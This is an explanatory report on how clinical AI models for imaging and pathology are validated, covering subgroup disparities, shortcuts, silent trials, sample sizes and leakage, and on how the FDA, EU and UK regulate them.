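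Comparing a model's accuracy across recorded categories such as sex may miss groups on which it does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for such groups among chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups it found, a wider spread than across the recorded categories. Some of that spread may come from differences in how common the disease was in each group.

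### Demographic shortcut or real biology?

If a model can read a patient's age from an image, it may use age as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Researchers often test for this by removing information about age and sex from the model's embeddings and retraining the classifier. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the model relied on a shortcut. But glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and ageing change how the optic nerve looks. Removing signs of age might therefore also remove real signs of glaucoma.

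A test that separates the two explanations appeared in November 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease. If removing them still lowers the AUC, they must share real disease signs with the image. Removing any information can lower accuracy a little, so Sharma also removed ages and sexes that had been shuffled between patients, and subtracted that loss:

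excess loss = loss with real age and sex − loss with shuffled age and sex

An excess loss near zero points to a shortcut.

In PAPILA, a small collection, the healthy people were younger than the patients. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma by 0.057 with RETFound and 0.090 with DINOv2, but the loss disappeared in 79 pairs matched by age. On a larger collection, RETFound still had a small excess loss after matching by age alone, but not after matching by both age and sex. Chest X-ray models gave similar results, so Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all the losses.

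This is convincing for the chest X-rays, but less so for the eyes. Sharma artificially made diseased eyes look older to RETFound. The AUC fell by 0.081 without matching, but the excess loss was only 0.004, below the 0.005 that the test can reliably detect. The test could therefore miss a moderate amount of real biology.

Fine-tuning part of RETFound made its age shortcut stronger on PAPILA. Its AUC hardly changed (0.826 before and 0.827 to 0.837 after), but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. In screening, such a model would send more healthy older people to a specialist, who would correct the mistake. It would also tend to give younger people with glaucoma lower scores, and their disease could go unnoticed for years.

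*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found that removing demographic information reduced the gaps between age groups in how often chest X-ray models classified sick patients as healthy. But the usual methods remove only the information that a linear classifier can detect. After Sharma applied one of these methods to RETFound on the larger eye collection, a small neural network could still identify people over 60 almost as well as before (AUC 0.721, against 0.722).

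### Conditions for a low-risk use

A screening use is low-risk if doctors can reverse any action taken because of the result. Moving an X-ray down the reading list is reversible if a radiologist reads it the next day. Sending a patient home is reversible only if someone has a reason to call the patient back before the disease progresses.

The patient should also have a later test that doesn't depend on the model. A biopsy after a suspicious mammogram is such a test, but only women with a positive result get one. For the others, a radiologist who reads the mammogram before seeing the AI's answer can provide a fairly independent check.

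Programmes need to follow up negative results by re-reading a sample and matching screening records with later cancer diagnoses. This matters most when no human reads the negatives, because without follow-up, patients would have to discover missed cancers themselves.

Finally, the programme needs to know how the model performs at its own site, with its own scanner and threshold. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a clinic has to screen about 14,300 women to see 100 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. If one group of women had only 10 of those cancers and the model found 8, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Clinics with the same equipment would therefore have to pool their results or test the model on stored images of earlier cancers.

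## What evidence is needed before clinical use?

Developers and hospitals test a medical AI model in stages. Each stage tests something different, so a model can pass one and fail the next. The table compares the evidence a tumour-grading tool needs with what may be enough for a worklist tool, which only decides which images a doctor reads first.

| Test | Question it answers | Grading tool | Worklist tool |
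|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Does the model work on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data? | Needed | Needed |
| External validation | Does it work at other hospitals? | Needed for each grade | Needed, mainly for urgent cases |
| Rescans on several scanners | Does the answer change when only the scanner does? | Needed | A check on the hospital's own scanner may do |
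| Silent running | Does it work on live cases, while doctors can't see its answers? | Needed | Needed |
| Reader study | Do doctors decide better with it? | Needed | May be unnecessary |
| Prospective trial | Does using it help patients, or at least not harm them? | Needed, though not always randomised | Needed only to show a benefit |
| Monitoring after launch | Does it keep working? | Needed | Needed |

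In their review *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence a tool needs depends on its risk and intended use. Mistakes by a worklist tool mostly cause delays, while mistakes by a grading tool can change a patient's treatment.

A safe worklist tool may still not lead to earlier diagnosis. Bertolaccini and colleagues describe LungIMPACT, a trial in which AI read chest X-rays in both groups but reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days. Reports came sooner on those days, but the time to a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly.

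### What each test can catch

External validation can mean several things. The Karolinska group's protocol for testing its prostate model (*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*) defines a test as fully external only if the patients, laboratory and scanner are all new to the model, and as partly external if the training data included images from the scanner.

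A model may seem to fail at a new hospital because the pathologists there grade differently. The group planned to have one experienced pathologist regrade some of the slides from most of the hospitals. If the model agrees well with that pathologist everywhere but poorly with the local grades at one hospital, local grading habits are the likely cause. The group also rescanned 287 slides on five machines and 503 on two to isolate the effect of the scanner.

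A silent run can reveal problems that tests on stored images miss. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a swollen kidney in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the team ran it silently on new patients. No doctor acted on those predictions. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent tests. A silent run also shows whether images reach the model and how long an answer takes.

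A reader study has to give doctors the information they would normally have. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (Yin and Ho, 2026) criticises a study in which a model seemed to beat four pathologists at identifying molecular types of bladder cancer. The pathologists had seen only 186 small tiles from 36 patients. When they later saw whole slides with hints from the model, their accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. The study can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of seeing the whole slide.

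There is little published evidence on monitoring after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases and found only 18 studies of how clinical AI behaves or is overseen after development. Few of these followed a system in live use, and much of that evidence came from radiology. For eye screening, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists published post-launch evidence for LumineticsCore and Retmarker, but none for EyeArt, AEYE-DS and several other products.

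### A lung cancer model tested on live cases

One of the most complete validations of a pathology foundation model so far concerns lung adenocarcinoma, the most common form of lung cancer. Some of these tumours have a mutation in the EGFR gene, and patients with the mutation need different drugs. DNA sequencing finds the mutation but takes two to three weeks. A rapid test takes about two days, but it misses some mutations and uses up tissue from tiny biopsies.

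*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a model trained to predict the mutation from an ordinary stained slide. The team made it by fine-tuning Prov-GigaPath, a pathology foundation model, on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

| Test | Scans | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, Memorial Sloan Kettering | 1,742 | 0.847 |
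| Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 294, 241 and 259 | 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |
| All external scans together | 1,484 | 0.870 |
| Silent trial, Memorial Sloan Kettering | 197 | 0.890 |

The study describes the 1,484 external images as slides, but many are repeat scans. Mount Sinai's slides are counted up to three times each, and the 76 Munich scans come from 41 patients, so there were about 950 different slides. Mount Sinai also had the highest AUCs and supplied more than half of the scans, which makes the overall AUC of 0.870 higher than a typical new hospital could expect. The European samples are small, so chance may explain part of their lower AUCs.

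The team compared the scanners on the 224 Mount Sinai slides that all three had scanned successfully. The correlation between EAGLE's scores was 0.935 for one pair of scanners and about 0.83 for the other two pairs. That is fairly good, but a correlation, like the AUC in the earlier scanner example, is unaffected by a constant shift in the scores. The Karolinska protocol specifies a more useful figure, the percentage of slides on which the model's answer changes between scanners.

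Before the silent trial, Campanella and colleagues fixed EAGLE's thresholds using earlier patients. Tumours with very low scores would count as negative and those with very high scores as positive, without the rapid test. Tumours with scores in between would still have the test. EAGLE then ran on new cases from May to August 2024 and produced results in a median of 44 minutes.

With the strictest thresholds, hospitals could have skipped 18% of rapid tests, less than the 25% the team had expected based on the earlier patients. With the loosest, they could have skipped 43%, and 96.3% of negative results would have been correct, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in the past. The confidence interval for the 96.3% runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the new procedure could still be somewhat worse than the old one.

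The silent trial took place at the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so it tested the model on new patients but not in a new laboratory. It also covered only primary tumours, because EAGLE did much worse on tumours that had spread (an internal AUC of 0.75, against 0.90 for primary tumours). The team says a trial in which doctors act on the results is still needed.

EAGLE's results can't show whether a foundation model grades tumours well. Its predictions were checked against DNA sequencing, which doesn't depend on a pathologist's opinion, whereas experts often disagree about a tumour's grade. EAGLE also makes only a yes-or-no prediction. Patients still have their tumours sequenced, which would correct a wrong prediction within weeks. Bertolaccini and colleagues warn that a tool meant to replace such testing would need much stronger evidence, because a false negative could deny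 a patient an effective drug.

### Bladder cancer

Most models have been through far fewer tests. Yin and Ho sorted 52 studies of AI for bladder cancer by the strongest evidence each provided:

- 31 had only an internal test.
- 14 had a test on stored data from other hospitals or several centres.
- 5 had a reader study.
- 2 had a prospective test.
- None had a randomised trial.

They also looked at six pathology foundation models, including UNI, CONCH, PRISM2 and Prov-GigaPath, and found that nobody had externally validated any of them for bladder cancer. PathOrchestra's developers reported more than 95% accuracy on bladder slides, but only in an internal test. Surgeons often remove bladder tumours in pieces with a heated instrument, so the slides tend to contain blood and burnt tissue. A model that works well on breast or lung slides may not work as well on these.

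Yin and Ho did not try to find every study, so they may have missed some validations. Their finding also applies only to pathology. They describe ViNet, an MRI model that predicts whether a bladder tumour has grown into the muscle. Its encoder was pretrained without labels on more than 40,000 images. ViNet's AUC was 0.87 at the hospital that trained it but 0.75 on 100 patients from two other hospitals, a drop doctors would not have known about without an external test.

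### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a hospital tests a grading model on 300 slides and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n slides is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no dangerous errors on 300 test slides, the upper limit on its dangerous error rate is about 1%. A hospital that grades 10,000 slides a year could therefore have up to about 100 dangerous errors a year.

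A test that does find errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. GleasonAI made five clinically significant errors on 337 Iraqi slides, a rate of 1.5%. The true rate could be less than half or more than double that (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6% to 3.4%).

Good models can also fail small tests. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 slides. A team would need about 1,900 slides to have an 80% chance of showing that the model's error rate is below 1%.

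These numbers apply to each grade separately, because a model that never misses grade 1 may still miss grade 5. The Karolinska protocol includes 515 slides from a French laboratory. The table shows that even an error-free result on these slides could prove little about a model's performance on the higher grades.

| Grade | Slides in the French collection | Upper limit after no errors | Similar slides needed to find 300 of this grade |
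|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 373 | 0.8% | About 400 |
| 1 | 87 | 3.4% | About 1,800 |
| 2 | 28 | 10% | About 5,500 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | About 51,500 |
| 4 | 10 | 26% | About 15,500 |
| 5 | 6 | 39% | About 25,800 |

A team can avoid reading tens of thousands of slides by searching hospital archives for high-grade cases. A test with 300 slides in each of the six categories would need 1,800 slides, or 5,400 scans if each slide were scanned on three scanners. High grades are rarer in routine work, so the test's predictive values would not apply there, but the error rate within each grade should be about the same.

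Even 300 slides may provide less information than 300 independent slides would, because errors on slides from the same man are often correlated. A common correction divides the number of slides by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of slides per man and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same man. With ten slides from each of 30 men and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 slides provide about as much information as 158 independent slides. If no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is then 1.9% rather than 1%.

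The Karolinska group did no formal sample-size calculation, saying that it wanted to estimate accuracy with confidence intervals and that the number of stored slides was fixed. This is reasonable for overall agreement, but it leaves some grades almost untested at some hospitals.

The team also has to decide which errors count as dangerous. The protocol, like the Iraqi study, counts only confusions between benign tissue and grade 2 or higher. Grading a grade 4 tumour as grade 1 doesn't count, although that error could put the man on surveillance. A test of a grading tool should have a separate limit for such errors, because they affect treatment more than confusing grade 4 with grade 5 does.

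### Leakage and protocols

A large test can still mislead if there is leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers beforehand. The simplest kind occurs when the training and test sets both contain slides from the same patient. The Karolinska group put all of a patient's slides in the same set, and used slides without a patient identifier only for training. It also planned to count only one scan of each slide in its main tests, which avoids the repeat scans included in EAGLE's external total.

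Shared public datasets cause a less obvious kind of leakage. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each of which would be right 80% of the time on new patients, and tests them all on the same 200 public slides. If their errors are unrelated, chance alone will make the best version look about 85% accurate. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. The same thing happens across a field when many teams keep the methods that did best on the same dataset.

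A foundation model's test results can also be too high if the encoder's pretraining data included the test images. Even without labels, the encoder could have learned how those laboratories' slides look, an advantage it won't have at a new hospital. Bertolaccini and colleagues warn that developers don't always report fully where their pretraining images came from, so outside researchers can't always check for this overlap.

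A protocol published in advance limits how much a team can adjust its analysis to the results. The Karolinska group published its plan on 7 July 2024 and locked the model's design on 16 August. The final validation followed in 2025. The plan specified which slides the group would use for testing and which measures it would report, and it ruled out changing thresholds on the test slides. Readers would therefore notice if the group dropped a hospital with poor results.

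A protocol can't fix a misleading dataset. Pathologists often mark cancer with ink on the glass, and a model can learn to detect the ink instead of the cancer. The Karolinska group hid marks that were next to the tissue. If ink covered the tissue, the group either washed and rescanned the slide or left it out.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Researchers have agreed on several checklists for writing up AI studies, each for a different kind of study.

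| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | Source of the images, scanners used, thresholds fixed beforehand, how outside data differ from training data |
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a prediction model | Reasons for the sample size, how the model's performance was measured, differences between hospitals, where to find the protocol |
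| DECIDE-AI | Small, early studies of AI in clinical use | Safety and how users work with the system |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Version of the algorithm, which images qualify, how doctors use the output, analysis of errors |

STARD-AI, the newest of the reporting guidelines, adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

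A study can follow a reporting checklist completely and still show that a model is bad, or test it too weakly to tell, for example on 40 slides from one hospital. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) states that its checklist doesn't measure a study's quality, and refers readers to a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging the risk of bias. The checklist includes an item on justifying the sample size, but it sets no minimum size or accuracy.

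Complete reporting still helps, because a hospital can't judge what a paper leaves out. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of the requirements, but many didn't state the algorithm's version or refer to a protocol. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the product tested in the trial. One research team's filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blanks beside sample size, error analysis and registration, all of which matter for judging rare errors.

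### Should hospitals wait for randomised trials?

The main argument for randomised trials is that a model's accuracy doesn't show what happens to patients. Doctors may follow a wrong grade, ignore a right one or treat the patient the same way regardless. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge medical AI as they would a treatment, by whether it improves patients' outcomes. The LungIMPACT trial, for example, failed to confirm a benefit that had seemed likely. Randomised trials of AI are also feasible, since 65 were published within a few years of CONSORT-AI.

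The main argument against requiring trials that measure deaths is that deaths from a wrong grade would be rare and slow to appear. Suppose 3% of men die of prostate cancer within ten years of a biopsy, and better grading would reduce this to 2.4%. A trial would need about 11,500 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and ten years of follow-up. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Waiting also harms patients if the model grades better than the pathologists available, which may well be true at a hospital with no prostate specialist.

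A trial can avoid much of the wait for survival data by measuring an earlier outcome. For a grading tool, researchers could measure how often an expert panel disagrees with the pathologist's final grade, or how often the panel's grade would have led to different treatment advice. These outcomes don't prove that patients live longer, but they include the tool's effect on the pathologist, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

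If researchers randomise individual patients, a pathologist who sees the model's grades for some patients may grade the others differently, which would hide part of the tool's effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals, or by having hospitals start using the tool one after another in random order. The second design suits a health service that plans to introduce the tool everywhere, but researchers must separate the tool's effect from other changes over time.

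It seems reasonable to require a randomised trial before a model's grade replaces a pathologist's, because most of the model's errors would then go unchecked. If pathologists record their own grade first and the model only prompts a second look, a silent run, a reader study and a closely monitored introduction may be enough. In either case, a new version would need at least another silent run, since the earlier studies tested only the old one.

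## What do regulators and laboratory standards require?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a finished product for a stated use. It doesn't authorise an encoder such as UNI for general medical use. Products that share an encoder each need their own authorisation, and a company that sells authorised software for finding cancer needs a further authorisation to sell it for grading cancer.

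The FDA took the same position in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. The FDA paper also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency. A device manufacturer could then refer to that file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a filing would not authorise the model for use in any device.

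### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

Most AI imaging products reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

A new kind of product has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route instead. The FDA then creates a new class of device and sets requirements for its testing and labelling, called special controls. High-risk products need premarket approval, which is stricter.

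The FDA has authorised prostate software through both routes. Paige Prostate went through De Novo in 2021, when the FDA explained that later products of the same type could use 510(k). The Israeli company Ibex used 510(k) for Galen Second Read, which the FDA (2025) cleared with Paige Prostate as its predicate.

A 510(k) application compares a product with its predicate, so the company does not usually have to show that patients do better with the new product. A clearance is therefore much weaker evidence of benefit to patients than a trial like MASAI.

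### DeepHealth's chest X-ray software

In September 2026, the company DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, which it had built on a foundation model. The software marks suspected abnormalities in four categories, listed in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026):

- nodules
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung
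- abnormalities in the middle of the chest or where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs
- abnormalities in the space around the lungs, such as air that can make a lung collapse

*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the clearance is for adjunctive use, so the software assists a radiologist who reads the X-ray. The article does not describe the test images or give sensitivity or specificity. A hospital would need those two figures for each of the four categories, and they are usually in the public summary that accompanies a 510(k) clearance.

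European customers already use the same underlying model to analyse more than 2.8 million examinations a year, which shows that the software can run at scale but not how accurate it is.

DeepHealth expects the foundation model to speed up the development of further features, and it may well do so, since each new finding needs only a new classifier. But a good encoder doesn't guarantee a good classifier, so the FDA's decision on four categories is no evidence of how well a classifier for a fifth category would perform.

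DeepHealth describes its product as one of the first of its kind. The ICE Community reports that the FDA has also cleared software from Aidoc that looks for rib fractures and is based on the company's own foundation model. That software is a triage tool that reorders a worklist. Neither product's clearance involves grading tumours.

### Updates approved in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance before it sells a significantly changed version of its product. This is awkward for AI developers, who often want to retrain a model or support another scanner. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree on specified changes with the FDA beforehand. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes what the company will change and how it will assess the result.

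Suppose a company wants to add scanners to a cancer detection product. Its plan might commit it to rescanning 300 slides on each new scanner and accepting the scanner only if at least 97% of the slides keep the same classification. Under the plan, the company could add scanners that pass without another application, but it couldn't add those that fail. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to propose and justify its own.

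The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, according to Covington. Its final guidance for AI products is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Changes under a plan have to stay within the product's intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a detection aid into a grading tool.

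Replacing the encoder would probably be hard to fit into a plan. A new encoder changes every embedding, so the manufacturer would have to retrain the classifier and repeat most of the tests. If another company supplies the foundation model, the manufacturer also has to know when that company updates it. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could ensure that it does.

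The broader guidance on AI-enabled software is less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft covering the design, testing and later management of these products (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The agency put it on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. It was still a draft in October 2026, but the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding, although a company that ignores it can expect more questions about its application.

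### Breakthrough designation is not clearance

Two companies received Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026 for software that drafts radiology reports. Aidoc's product, First Read, analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai's software also uses the patient's earlier images and reports, and their history.

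The FDA's Breakthrough Device designation gives a company closer contact with FDA staff and priority when it applies for authorisation, but it does not allow the company to sell the product. Harrison.ai's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the software as investigational and not cleared. It adds that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. That share may rise, because some of the others are recent and still in development.

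The company also reports that, in a small pilot study, radiologists finished their reports 49% faster with a draft. In a separate internal test, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 kinds of finding. Neither result shows how many false findings the drafts contained or how often radiologists would leave them in. This omission matters because of automation bias, since accepting a draft takes less effort than correcting it.

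The FDA's discussion paper is about uses such as report drafting. It proposes judging risk on two scales, which Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first runs from software that only informs, through software that directs a doctor towards an action, to fully autonomous software. The second is the harm that a wrong output could cause. Tumour grading isn't usually generative, but on these scales a tool that reports a grade would rank well above one that reorders a worklist.

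The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past. It has good reason to be reluctant in screening, where missed tumours can stay hidden for a long time.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

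### Which prostate products may report a grade?

The three American authorisations below allow quite different uses, and none of them covers grading.

| Product | Authorised use in the United States | Reports a grade |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | After the pathologist's first reading, marks the one spot most likely to be cancer | No |
| Galen Second Read (now Ibex Prostate Detect) | Flags biopsies that a pathologist first called benign | No |
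| ArteraAI Prostate | Estimates the 10-year risk of distant spread and of death from prostate cancer | No |

Galen Second Read's authorised use limits the harm its errors can do. A pathologist looks again at a case if the software raises a false alarm, and the original diagnosis stands if it misses a cancer. Its clearance excludes ruling out cancer or avoiding a pathologist's reading, the uses that would save a laboratory the most work.

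An algorithm may be able to do more than its clearance allows. Urology Times (2025) describes a published study in which Ibex's AI detected cancer with an AUC of 0.991 and separated low-grade from high-grade samples with an AUC of 0.941, but the American clearance covers only detection. In Europe, both Ibex and Paige have sold versions that report Gleason grades, and the Paige system that Browning and colleagues studied in England also gave grades. A hospital therefore has to check the authorised use in its own country, because the brand name and the published studies may refer to a different version.

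ArteraAI Prostate is based on patient outcomes instead of the grading scale. Its developers trained it on data from clinical trials and studies, including 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. In a test on 886 patients reported in the FDA's summary, the 10-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in the group the software classified as high-risk, 3.3% in the low-risk group, and 8.1% overall.

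The product still depends partly on the pathologist's grade, because a pathologist must first confirm that the man has cancer and then choose the slide with the highest Gleason score for the software to analyse. If the pathologist overlooks a small area of pattern 5 on another slide, the software may never analyse it.

### The European Union

The European Union classes software that analyses tissue slides as an in vitro diagnostic device, because the tissue has been removed from the body. It classes software that analyses mammograms, X-rays or eye photographs as a medical device. Each type has its own regulation, and both regulations date from 2017.

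The diagnostics regulation has four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D. Software for cancer screening, diagnosis or staging belongs in class C, so a grading tool does too. Under the device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to III if a wrong decision could lead to death or irreversible harm.

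For all of these classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, has to assess the product before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark. Under the older diagnostics rules, manufacturers could declare most pathology software compliant themselves. Transitional arrangements allow some of these class C products to stay on sale until the end of 2028. A hospital therefore can't tell from the CE mark alone whether anyone outside the company has examined a grading tool, but it can ask for the notified body's certificate.

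A hospital can also make a diagnostic device for its own patients without a CE mark, if it meets conditions that include having a suitable quality system. This exemption matters more now that foundation models are available, because a pathology department with a few thousand graded slides could train its own classifier on a frozen encoder, and no notified body would check the result.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second set of requirements. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical product that a notified body must assess. The manufacturer has to manage the quality of its training data, keep logs, state the product's accuracy in the instructions and design the product so that people can oversee it. The oversight rules also require manufacturers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Like the American change plans, the Act lets a manufacturer make changes without a new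 assessment if it specified them at the first one.

The Act also sets duties for general-purpose AI models, but these are unlikely to apply to an encoder like UNI. The European Commission's guidelines are mainly aimed at very large models that generate text, images or video, whereas UNI only produces embeddings.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it went further and proposed that most of these duties be introduced through the medical device rules instead of applying directly to devices. Manufacturers therefore need to check their deadline in the Act as amended, not in the 2024 text.

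### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and follow the older European rules. Manufacturers can still declare most pathology software compliant themselves, and hospitals can also use products with a European CE mark. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, is working on a framework better suited to generative AI. It discussed the framework with the FDA at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. But legal permission to sell a product does not bring it into national screening. The UK National Screening Committee separately advises ministers on changes to the screening programmes.

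### What a laboratory has to verify

Regulators base their decisions on tests done in laboratories other than the one that will use the product. Under US federal rules known as CLIA (the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments), a laboratory also has to show that it can match the manufacturer's stated accuracy and precision before it reports results from a cleared test. If it modifies the test, it has to establish the test's performance itself. Laboratories in Europe and Britain that are accredited under the international standard ISO 15189 have similar duties.

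The choice of scanner can determine which of these two situations applies. The clearance for Galen Second Read names only the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner. A laboratory that used the software with another scanner would go beyond the cleared use and could no longer rely on Ibex's figures.

In a guideline updated in 2021, the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, recommends that a laboratory using digital slides test its whole-slide imaging system on at least 60 cases for each main use. A pathologist reads each case both on screen and under the microscope, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should find out why.

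Passing the guideline's test shows that a person can work from a screen. It does not validate an AI model, because a slight change in colour that a pathologist hardly notices could shift the model's probabilities. The College's 2024 concept paper on machine learning recommends that laboratories evaluate models on their own cases, but this is not an accreditation rule.

Sixty cases are also too few to measure rare errors. If the readings agree in 57 of 60 cases (95%), the true rate of disagreement could be from 1% to 14%. A grading model would need a larger test with more high-grade slides.

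### Is there a numerical standard for calibration or a new scanner?

The American, European and British rules described here set no maximum calibration error for a medical AI model, and no minimum agreement between its outputs before and after a change of scanner. Manufacturers must test their models and report performance, but they mostly choose the measures and limits themselves, subject to review.

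ArteraAI Prostate illustrates the gap for calibration. Among men in its low-risk category, the estimated 10-year risk of distant spread was 9.0% for African American patients and 2.9% for others. The same "low risk" result may mean about three times the risk for African American patients. The test included only 72 African American patients, so the 9.0% estimate is very uncertain, and the FDA advises doctors to take this into account. The FDA still authorised the product because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

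The evidence on scanners is similarly limited. The company tested reproducibility on 52 samples at three laboratories, but all three used the same Philips model. Given Thiringer and colleagues' results, agreement among these scanners is little evidence of how the system would perform on another manufacturer's. ArteraAI's authorisation does include a change control plan for adding scanners, which at least provides a formal way to require testing on them.

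A single limit for all products would be hard to justify. An expected calibration error of 0.05 might be harmless in a worklist tool but dangerous in a grading tool if most of the error fell on grade 5 tumours. Regulators could instead require each manufacturer to publish limits for its own product, by grade and at the decision threshold, along with the largest shift it will accept on a new scanner.

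A laboratory would not need many slides to check for such a shift. Suppose it rescans 60 slides and the new machine lowers the log-odds of cancer by 0.48 on average, as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between slides. The 95% confidence interval for the average shift is about 0.33 to 0.63, so the laboratory could be confident that the scanner had changed the model's output. But it can run this check only if the product displays its scores. Galen Second Read gives users a score for slides it flags and no further output for the rest, so a laboratory could not see the scores of cancers that had fallen below the threshold.
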